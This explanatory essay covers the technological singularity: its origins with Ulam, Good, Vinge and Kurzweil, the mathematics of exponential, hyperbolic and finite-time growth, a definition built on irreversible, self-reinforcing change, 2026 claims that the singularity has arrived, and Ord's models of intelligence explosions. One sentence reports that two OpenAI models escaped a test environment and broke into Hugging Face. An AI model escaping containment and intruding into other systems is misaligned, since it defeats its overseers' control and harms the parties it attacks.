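# The technological singularity: defining it as irreversible, self-reinforcing change, and whether a step function can model it

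## Where the word came from and the curves it refers to

The technological singularity is a proposed transition after which technology, usually through artificial intelligence (AI), has radically and permanently changed human affairs. Some writers define it as the arrival of machines more intelligent than any human, while others define it as the acceleration of technical change in general. Mathematicians developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and a science-fiction writer and an inventor later popularized it. People now also apply the word to the present. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had already arrived.

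It is unclear what such a statement commits anyone to, partly because "singularity" was a technical term in mathematics and physics long before anyone applied it to technology. Most of the people who borrowed the word did not mean it in its strict mathematical sense, and one said so explicitly.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The oldest known use of "singularity" to describe technological change is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who did early work on game theory and computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

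Ulam's account ends there, without a date for the conversation or any mention of intelligent machines. The sentence is his own summary, although later writers often quote it as von Neumann's. In the theory of complex functions, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches neither a single finite value nor infinity. Ulam probably intended nothing so precise, but he liked to borrow mathematical terms. On the next page he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Ulam also recorded that von Neumann's forecasts were mostly right about the events leading to the Second World War and about its military course, but wrong about a further calamity that he thought extremely likely soon afterwards.

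The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, although he did not call it a singularity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, drafted in 1963 and published in 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

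Good considered two objections. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good granted that a machine of only average intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. The other objection came from a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good answered that the machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. His argument doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than the one before, or how long each would take to design, so it is compatible with an explosion that lasts a week or a century.

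Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's mechanism. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, identifies that piece as the first use of the term in its present technological sense. Vinge's better-known text is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper he gave at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it: intelligent computers, computer networks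 that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He based his confidence in the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded". Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, he argued, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and people. Vinge thought von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He also said the singularity might not happen if people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. Hardware performance would then level off early in the twenty-first century,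 and the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the weight back on acceleration. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". His questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near* put machine intelligence on a level with human intelligence "within a quarter century", that is, by about 2030. The machines are part of a longer story for him, since he holds that all technological evolution accelerates, and that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that assumption he expected the twenty-first century to bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (A rate that doubles smoothly every ten years gives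 nearer 15,000, which is the same order of magnitude.)

Kurzweil read the same assumption into Ulam's sentence, taking it to claim that human progress is exponential. Ulam had written only that progress was accelerating, and many curves accelerate without being exponential. Kurzweil was careful about the mathematics of his own claim, however, writing that growth would be steep enough to look vertical before the middle of the century, but that strictly speaking the rates "will still be finite".

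### The mathematical and the physical sense

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function becomes infinite or is otherwise undefined. A simple example is 1/x at x = 0. As x approaches zero from above, 1/x grows without limit, and at zero it has no value. When the variable is time, the point is a date and is usually called a finite-time singularity.

In physics, "singularity" refers to a place where a theory stops applying. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite curvature of space and time at the centre of a black hole. Most physicists conclude that the theory has been pushed beyond the conditions it can describe and that a better one would give a different answer, not that something there really is infinite.

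Vinge's discarded models belong to the physical sense, and his 1983 piece compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. A model's predictions can fail without any quantity becoming infinite. Newton's mechanics, for example, gives wrong answers for bodies moving near the speed of light, though every number involved is finite. Kurzweil instead used a black hole's event horizon, the boundary from inside which nothing can return. General relativity still works at the horizon, which is not a singularity in either sense. His comparison conveys that people outside cannot see in and that anyone who crosses cannot come back.

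In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg collected nine uses of the term and found several of them in Vinge's essay alone. Only one, infinite progress in a finite time, is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Sandberg noted that few people, if any, think it plausible. He complained that the name still leads readers to assume that a mathematical infinity must be involved, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

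### Five curves

A little algebra, using two measures, can settle whether a given kind of growth leads to an infinity. The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per unit of time divided by its present size, usually stated as a percentage per year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. For growth at a constant rate r, compounded continuously, the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave the example of a bank account that grows at 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years. An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years.

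Five curves recur in arguments about the singularity. In the formulas below, x is some quantity and t is time in years.

Linear growth, such as x = 1 + 0.1t, adds the same amount every year. That amount becomes a smaller share of the total as the total rises, so the growth rate falls from 10% a year at the start to 5% by year 10.

Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor every year, as in x = e^(0.1t), where e is about 2.718. The growth rate stays at 10% and the doubling time at 6.9 years. Kurzweil illustrated this with a pond plant that doubles every few days. When it covers less than 1% of a lake, the owner sees no danger, but seven more doublings multiply its area by 128 and cover the lake. This surprises the owner, even though the plant has grown at the same percentage rate throughout. Because that rate is constant, an exponential has no special moment at which it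 "takes off". The bend that Kurzweil called the "knee of the curve" appears at a different point on a graph depending on the scale of the axes.

Hyperbolic growth has the form C/(T − t), and here x = 1/(1 − 0.1t) = 10/(10 − t). Its growth rate is 1/(10 − t), which rises from 10% a year at the start to 20% in year 5 and 100% in year 9. The first doubling takes 5 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time after each doubling is therefore 5 years, then 7.5, then 8.75, and so on, approaching 10 years but never reaching it, so an unlimited number of doublings fits in before year 10.

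A logistic curve is S-shaped. It grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 5 and the same initial growth rate of 10% a year, its formula is x = 5/(1 + 4e^(−0.125t)).

A step function has one constant value before a given moment and another after it. The one used here is x = 1 before year 9 and x = 10 from year 9 on. Its growth rate is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump.

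| Curve | Formula | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + 0.1t | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Exponential | e^(0.1t) | 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 1 | 2 | 10 | infinite |
| Logistic | 5/(1 + 4e^(−0.125t)) | 1 | 1.59 | 2.18 | 2.33 |
| Step | 1 before year 9, then 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

For the first five years, the four smooth curves are hard to tell apart with a measurement error of 20% or so. By year 9, the hyperbola has reached 10 and the exponential about 2.5. The logistic curve is still close to the exponential then, but by year 50 the logistic is at 4.96, close to its ceiling, and the exponential is at 148.

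At year 10 the hyperbolic formula requires division by zero. "Infinite" in the table means that the values exceed every bound as year 10 approaches and that there is no value at year 10 itself. After that the formula gives numbers again, but they are useless. In year 11 it yields −10, which would make no sense if x stood for a population or the output of an economy. The mathematical singularity is therefore also a singularity in the physicist's sense, a date after which this particular model stops giving meaningful results.

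Whether anything real grows like this is disputed. Felten saw no theoretical reason to expect it of machine intelligence, and thought that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment under the post, Paul Christiano objected that the human population had done so over its long history, as its growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%. He did not expect growth rates to keep rising indefinitely. Even a rising growth rate is not enough to reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's "double" exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but is still finite on every date. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, as they do for the hyperbola.

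An exponential fails that test because its doubling time never shrinks. At 10% a year, the curve in the table, e^(0.1t), passes 100 after 46 years and a trillion after 276. A higher growth rate would only bring those dates forward. The value is still finite on every date, so exponential growth alone gives no mathematical singularity.

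## Defining the singularity as irreversible, self-reinforcing change

Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so people who expect it to bring about a technological singularity must mean something other than a mathematical singularity. Sandberg collected nine meanings of the word. One way to narrow it down is to require only that a change in technology be self-reinforcing and irreversible.

### Nine meanings

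Five of the nine meanings concern how fast technology changes. "Accelerating change", Kurzweil's main sense, is exponential or faster growth in technology, together with the economic and social change that accompanies it. "Self-improving technology" adds a cause, which is that better technology speeds up the development of even better technology. An "intelligence explosion" is Good's version, in which intelligent systems improve intelligent systems. "Infinite progress" is a finite-time singularity in the mathematical sense, where progress becomes infinite within a finite time. The "inflexion point" is the midpoint of a logistic curve, where growth begins to slow.

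The date assigned to a singularity depends on how the word is defined, even when people agree about the data. D. J. LePoire, whose work Sandberg reviewed, fitted logistic curves to the history of physics and put their overall midpoint at 1925. If a singularity is an inflexion point, physics had one around that year, but if it means accelerating change, the same fit implies that physics has been moving away from one ever since.

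In three more meanings, the singularity is an event. The "emergence of superintelligence" is the creation, by any route, of an intelligence greater than any human's. A "phase transition" is a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells first combined into larger organisms and came to depend on them. In a "complexity disaster", growing interconnection makes a system more productive but less stable, until a crisis ends the old pattern of growth. Sandberg's examples include a study of cities by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues, who found that wealth creation and innovation increase more than proportionally with population. In their model, a growing city eventually runs short of resources and collapses unless it innovates at ever shorter intervals.

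The ninth meaning, the "prediction horizon", is Vinge's point at which existing models fail. It depends on what forecasters know as much as on technology, since someone who knew more might be able to predict further ahead.

These meanings often appear together but don't have to. Sandberg described a simple model, based on an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which superintelligence arrives without acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts very low, rises by the same amount every year, and eventually overtakes it. This may seem sudden because people are much more sensitive to differences near the human level than far below it.

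Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) narrowed the choice to two definitions. A "weak" singularity occurs when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a "strong" one when it approaches infinity in a finite time. Kendiukhov preferred the strong definition because it avoids arguments about how to measure intelligence or where to set the threshold, since a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold. But he accepted that no real AI system could reach an infinite level. His definition is therefore convenient for modeling but can't be used to decide whether a singularity has happened.

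### The two conditions

Under the two-condition definition, a technological singularity is a change in technology that is both self-reinforcing and irreversible. A change is self-reinforcing if its results speed up further change of the same kind, and irreversible if it persists after its causes have gone. The two conditions are independent because self-reinforcement is about how a change proceeds, while irreversibility is about whether it lasts. The table compares them with Sandberg's nine meanings.

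| Meaning | Self-reinforcing? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Usually, though an outside cause could drive it | Not required |
| Self-improving technology | Yes | Not required |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Not required |
| Infinite progress | In most models | Not required |
| Inflexion point | Only until that point | Not required |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Not required | Not required |
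| Phase transition | Not required | Often |
| Complexity disaster | Yes | In at least one version |
| Prediction horizon | Not required | Not required |

The closest match is a less familiar meaning, the complexity disaster. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, studied world population, economic output and financial data. They concluded that the present era would end irreversibly, and that further innovation of the usual kind could not prevent this because innovation feeds the process. Kurzweil's definition, in which technology "irreversibly" transforms human life, also comes close when combined with his theory that each stage of progress helps produce the next.

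An intelligence explosion would satisfy the definition only if its effects were permanent. It would not count if engineers could switch the machines off and life then went back to what it had been. The definition also excludes a superintelligence that arrives by steady, linear progress, which many people would find odd because, to them, the singularity is the arrival of such a machine. Leaving out the prediction horizon seems a smaller loss, since people fail to predict many changes that are neither self-reinforcing nor permanent, such as next month's weather.

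A more common wording replaces self-reinforcement with loss of control. Mucci's (2024) explainer for IBM, *What is the technological singularity?*, describes a scenario in which technological growth becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible". It mentions self-improving machines as the cause of this scenario, not as part of its definition. The difference matters because a process can have either property without the other. In a nuclear reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, but operators hold the reaction steady by absorbing some of the neutrons. An asteroid on course for the Earth might be beyond anyone's control, but its motion is not self-reinforcing.

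### Testing the definition on cases

Self-reinforcing change can be reversible. In an epidemic, every infected person can infect others, but as people recover and become immune, each case leads to fewer new ones and the number of infections falls. In an asset bubble, rising prices attract buyers who hope for further rises, and their buying pushes prices up further. Once enough of them lose confidence, they sell, and falling prices prompt more selling. The rises in infections and prices are reversible, but the deaths in an epidemic are permanent, so whether an epidemic is irreversible depends on which change is meant.

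The extinction of a species is irreversible but not generally self-reinforcing. Removing every hunter, rat and pig from Mauritius would not bring back the dodo, but the dodo's disappearance did not generally make further extinctions come faster. If the loss of one species caused the loss of others that depended on it, the whole cascade could meet both conditions. Extinction is also not a technological change, though the loss of a craft when its last practitioner dies would follow the same pattern.

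Farming is harder to exclude because it was both self-reinforcing and irreversible. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, and larger populations cleared more land and tried out more crops and tools. Permanent towns brought food storage and trade, which supported still more farming. Once a population had grown well beyond what hunting and gathering could feed, it could not go back without mass starvation. Writing also meets both conditions. Written records made it easier to teach, govern and trade, and these activities created a need for more writing. Whether writing is permanent depends on the scale, since Greece lost its script for several centuries after the Mycenaean palaces collapsed around 1200 BC, but other societies kept theirs.

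Few people call farming or writing a singularity, but Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, an essay that follows the economist Robin Hanson, counts farming and the Industrial Revolution as singularity-like jumps in economic growth. Most people think of the singularity as something that has never happened before, so a definition that includes farming is too broad to match what they mean.

### Whether to add a third condition

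The definition needs a condition of scale, because trivial changes can also be irreversible and self-reinforcing. People learn the keyboard layout that most machines have, and manufacturers build the layout that most people know, so the layout spreads and long outlasts the typewriters it was designed for. To rule out cases like this, the Foresight Institute's essay proposes measuring a singularity by the growth rate of the whole world economy, so that local improvements don't count. Someone then has to choose a threshold. A condition of scale also doesn't exclude farming, which changed how almost everyone lives.

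Requiring speed would exclude farming, which spread over thousands of years. Christiano cited 0.1% a year as one historical growth rate for the human population, and at that rate a doubling takes about 700 years, too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. But the requirement would also exclude a transformation by AI that took two centuries, even if it ended in the same place as a fast one. Sandberg observed that writers already disagree about speed, with some expecting a singularity on the timescale of computers and others on the timescale of history.

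Loss of control is the most dramatic candidate and, on balance, the least useful. It doesn't clearly exclude farming, since no one could have stopped or steered its spread across a continent. But it would exclude Good's scenario if his machine turned out to be docile, since an intelligence explosion that people successfully managed would not count as a singularity. Whether people can control a powerful technology is an important question, but it is clearer if the answer is not already part of the definition.

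That leaves scale and speed as the better additions. Both are matters of degree, so some cases will be borderline. If the threshold were a world economy that doubles every year, for instance, the Industrial Revolution would fall well short.

### Objections to the word

Some critics would rather drop the term than fix it. Felten did not go that far in his post for Princeton CITP. He found no reason to expect infinite growth in machine intelligence, so he concluded that the AI singularity could hardly be a mathematical one. He left the question of what else it might be for a later post.

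Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Felten's claim that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially by citing economic output as well as population. Economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, he wrote, but over longer periods almost every measure of human output has grown faster than that. The question for him was whether growth could rise to 10% or even 100% a year before it met its limits, because "most people would count that as a singularity" if growth rates increased very much. He did not defend the idea of infinite growth.

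Felten and Christiano therefore disagree less than they appear to. Felten's argument works against a literal singularity, which Christiano wasn't proposing. Christiano's figures show that growth rates have risen greatly in the past, which weakens Felten's general rule, but they can't show that growth rates will rise again. Another commenter, Marcelo Lima, defined the singularity as the point at which machines surpass people and can go on to build better machines. His definition doesn't depend on how fast the machines improve, so arguments about growth rates don't affect it.

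The objection that the singularity is unphysical likewise applies only to infinite progress, and Sandberg would keep even the models that contain an infinity. He compared them to theories of gravity, whose singularities mark where the theory stops applying. In a model of growth, he argued, an infinity probably means that some other kind of growth will take over or that factors missing from the model will become important. One should judge the model mainly by how well it fits the past and present. This is a reasonable defence of such models, but it gives no reason to believe the date they imply for the infinity.

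Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, complained more broadly that the word "singularity" has too many meanings and is misleading in all of them. He thought it suggests that something either becomes infinite or happens only once, and that neither fits exponential growth, which looks the same at every point. He also denied that there is a single horizon beyond which prediction fails, because the limit ranges from a few seconds to billions of years depending on what one is trying to predict. He expected machines to overtake people gradually, because people differ in intelligence and machines are already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

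Tyler's reply to Kurzweil bears on the two-condition definition. He agreed that technology would probably transform human life irreversibly, but said that this had already happened and would keep happening, and that it should be called growth. Farming and writing are earlier examples that support his view. He recommended returning to Good's term "intelligence explosion", which is clearer but covers only one of the nine meanings of "singularity". Writers can also meet most of his complaint by saying which meaning they intend, though people who announce the singularity rarely do.

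### Claims that it has begun

In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". His evidence was mostly about self-reinforcement. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times more productive, and he called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code. He described a second loop in which the money AI earns pays for more data centres, and expected a third in which robots build other robots.

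If the singularity means self-improving technology, Altman's claim could well be true, but it may have been true for decades, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. An event horizon is a stronger idea, and it fits badly with the rest of the essay. Altman also wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit" and that progress follows "one smooth curve", which has no horizon to cross. He can't have meant a prediction horizon either, because he went on to predict what AI would do in 2026, 2027 and the 2030s.

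In July 2026 Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the term as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, bringing rapid progress that may be hard to control. By that definition, his claim needs evidence of an intelligence explosion. The interview came out days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. That incident is evidence of poor control, but it doesn't show that AI systems are improving each other.

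Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has made several versions of the claim. In January 2026, according to LaPresse (2026), he said that the world had entered the singularity, which he called "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". LaPresse's summary of his view also included exponential progress and AI that surpasses human intelligence. Of all the claims, this is the closest to the two-condition definition, but Musk's evidence was the improvement of algorithms, chips and data, which supports only the part about growth. A few weeks later, Fortune (2026) quoted him as seeing "just the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This conflicts with his earlier description, because a point of no return has no early stages. By the summer he was citing AI's abilities instead. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*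 (2026) quoted him as saying that AI was already superhuman "at many things", whereas Good's definition requires it to be superhuman at all intellectual activities. Musk also has a poor record on timing. Electrek (2026) pointed out that in 2024 he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would arrive by 2025.

Musk went further in November 2026, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that he didn't say which model he meant. It also reported a reply from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who pointed out that no car could yet drive itself in all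 conditions, whereas most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was just as impressed by the proof, but in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) he described superintelligence only as very close. He said that AI might soon automate its own research, since such research was much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. So even if everyone accepts the proof, it establishes superhuman ability in one field, and people still disagree about whether that amounts to superintelligence.

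Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a more modest claim in May 2026 when he told an audience that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". In an interview for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said he understood the word to mean "the era that we're in". Under that definition, the claim can hardly be false. He was more specific in July. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* quotes his estimate that the impact could be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times as fast. Economic statistics could eventually confirm or refute that estimate.

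The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of these people had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and found that none applied. People had not merged with machines through brain implants, he wrote, and could still see some way into the future. By his count, made some months before the Riemann announcement, current AI could do at most two of the ten tasks he thought a machine as good as the best humans should manage. He also argued that technology was not beyond human control, because people could switch AI off if they wanted to, and that mainly greed stopped them. But if greed always stops them, their ability to switch it off makes no practical difference.

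The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone would notice the moment of the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported that he compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller who crosses the event horizon is cut off forever from the rest of the universe while everything nearby looks the same as before. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI, but thought it still could not keep learning from experience. If he is right about the horizon, how daily life feels is no evidence of whether the change can be reversed.

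## How self-reinforcement produces accelerating growth

Self-reinforcing growth can fade, hold steady or run away, depending on how strongly each advance speeds up the next. One equation covers all three cases.

### The growth equation

Let A be some measure of technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and let A' be its rate of increase per year. A common model is

A' = kA^r

Here k is a positive constant, and the exponent r measures the strength of the feedback. (In the earlier formula for doubling times, r stood for a growth rate.) Doubling A multiplies the yearly increase by 2^r. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r−1). As A rises, the growth rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and rises if r is above 1.

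Any positive r makes the change self-reinforcing, but the percentage growth rate can still fall forever. With r = 0.5, for example, quadrupling A doubles the yearly increase. Since A is now four times as large, its percentage growth rate has halved.

For any r other than 1, integrating the equation gives

A^(1−r) = A0^(1−r) − k(r − 1)t

where A0 is the value of A at the start. If r is above 1, the left-hand side is a negative power of A, which approaches zero only as A goes to infinity. The right-hand side reaches zero at the time

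t* = 1/(k(r − 1)A0^(r−1))

and this is the finite-time singularity.

Suppose A0 = 1 and k = 0.1, so growth starts at 10% a year whatever r is. With r = 2, the singularity comes after 1/(0.1 × 1) = 10 years, and A follows the hyperbola from the earlier comparison of five curves. With r = 1.1, it comes after 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100 years. With r = 1, the solution is the exponential e^(0.1t), which never becomes infinite.

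| r | Formula for A | Years to double | Years to grow 100-fold | Years to grow a million-fold | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | 10 | 990 | 10 million | never |
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)^2 | 8.3 | 180 | 20,000 | never |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 6.9 | 46 | 138 | never |
| 1.1 | (1 − 0.01t)^(−10) | 6.7 | 37 | 75 | 100 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 5 | 9.9 | just under 10 | 10 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The time halves for r = 2, falls by about 7% for r = 1.1, and rises by about 41% for r = 0.5. The doubling times add up to a finite total only if r is above 1.

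The early part of a curve reveals little about r. The first doubling takes 6.9 years with r = 1 and 6.7 years with r = 1.1, a difference that few measurements could detect, though only the curve with r = 1.1 reaches infinity in finite time. The value of r also matters when it is too low to produce a singularity, since a million-fold increase takes 20,000 years with r = 0.5 and 138 years with r = 1.

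Some growth theorists have rejected every value of r except 1. According to Sandberg, they require that knowledge never become infinite and never start from nothing on a particular date. The second requirement rules out values below 1; with r = 0.5 in the example above, A was zero only 20 years before the start. Sandberg thought both requirements were too strict, which fits his defence of models that contain an infinity.

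### Where the exponent comes from

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) retells an example of how r could exceed 1, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, a version of Moore's law. Solomonoff imagined that AI systems took over the research behind it. Each doubling of computing speed would then double the researchers' speed and halve the time needed for the next one. If the first doubling took 2 years, the next would take 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... is 4, so computing speed would become infinite after 4 years. The relative growth rate in this example is proportional to A, so r = 2.

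The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the machines don't have to double in speed each generation to reach the singularity in a finite time. Suppose that the first generation takes 2 years and that the nth generation works n² times as fast as the first. The total time is then 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), or about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the sum 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) grows without limit, so the singularity never comes.

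Both versions assume that researchers who think twice as fast finish in half the time. As Ord pointed out, there are practical limits to how quickly a new generation of chips can be produced, and Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital to keep going.

The economist Charles Jones put the growing need for labour into an equation in 1995:

A' = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The number β is positive because researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more effort, an effect called "fishing out". The exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls if the number of researchers stays constant. Jones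 argued that growth had been steady because the number of researchers had grown too. The growth rate is δL^λ A^(−β), and it stays constant only if technology grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce.

AI changes the exponent because software can do the research. Suppose that AI systems do all of it and that A is their computational efficiency, meaning the amount of work they get out of each chip. The size of the AI workforce is then the available computing power C multiplied by A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

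A' = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. It leads to a singularity if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up progress more than the shortage of easy ideas slows it. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, replacing a fixed human workforce with AI raises r from 0.6 to 1.2. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.9, it raises r only from 0.1 to 0.7, and growth still slows down.

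Ord noted that this is strictly a model of a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He saw it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. However, it is an optimistic one because it leaves out the computing power that researchers need to run experiments.

### Why a loop that takes time can't reach infinity

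In the equation A' = kA^r, there is nothing between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord's paper, which came out in August 2026, shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaced kA^r with a general function f(A), so that A' = f(A). Growth is super-exponential if the growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually exceeds every bound. A singularity requires more than that. At any given level, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to get from A0 to infinity is

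t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

If this total is finite and f(A) stays positive as A increases without limit, there is a singularity. Ord called this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = kA^r with r above 1, the total yields the formula for t* given earlier.

The function A log A produces super-exponential growth but doesn't meet the condition. The relative growth rate, log A, rises without limit. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. The solution is a double exponential, the shape Kurzweil proposed for technology. If A' = 0.1A log A and A starts at about 2.7, it reaches 15 after 10 years, 1,600 after 20 and more than 500 million after 30.

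Ord suggested that super-exponential growth without a singularity could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. That would take a delicate balance, which even mild fishing out could upset, so on this view such growth is little more than a curiosity.

Growth in steps becomes the normal case once the model includes the generation time, which is the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart raises the volume in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, although the rise seems continuous. The steps in AI development can last months or years, because someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next.

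Suppose that each trip takes one year and adds A² to A. The smooth equation A' = A², starting from 1, becomes infinite after exactly one year. With yearly steps, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. The growth is explosive, but each value is finite because it comes from a finite number of finite additions. This is true however much each trip adds. It is also true if a trip takes only a day or an hour, as long as the time per trip never falls below some fixed minimum above zero.

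Reaching infinity by a given date therefore takes infinitely many trips before that date. Ord's theorem sets out two conditions for a singularity, which are necessary and jointly sufficient:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He called this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for puzzles about infinitely many steps.
- The gains in A add up to an infinite total. This is the boundlessness condition.

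If the Zeno and boundlessness conditions both hold, A passes every level before some fixed date. Without the Zeno condition, only finitely many trips can happen before any given date, so A is still finite then, however large the gains. If the boundlessness condition fails, A stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many trips.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If the generation times are 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each trip multiplies A by 2^A. Now suppose the nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years. These times add up to about 101 years, and there is a singularity at that point even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A. Reaching infinity therefore depends more on how fast the loop shortens than on how much each trip adds.

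Solomonoff's example meets both conditions, but only because its generation times halve forever. The 11th doubling would take about 17 hours and the 21st about a minute, which is too fast for any chip factory. Ord thought generation times were very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, so he expected any intelligence explosion to be super-exponential for a while without heading for a true singularity.

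Ord illustrated such growth with a measure of AI, A, that rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would multiply by about 1,300 in one year and 3 trillion in two, but would always remain finite. Fitting A' = kA^r to the first two growth rates would instead give an infinite A by the third month.

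Measurements over a limited period can't show whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on how f(A) behaves at all higher levels of A. In Ord's view, an r above 1 today is limited evidence that growth will run away, and an r below 1 is limited evidence that it won't. He recommended also considering how r has been changing and how far companies can shorten their generation times. He warned against treating the absence of a singularity as reassuring, since if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, every year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

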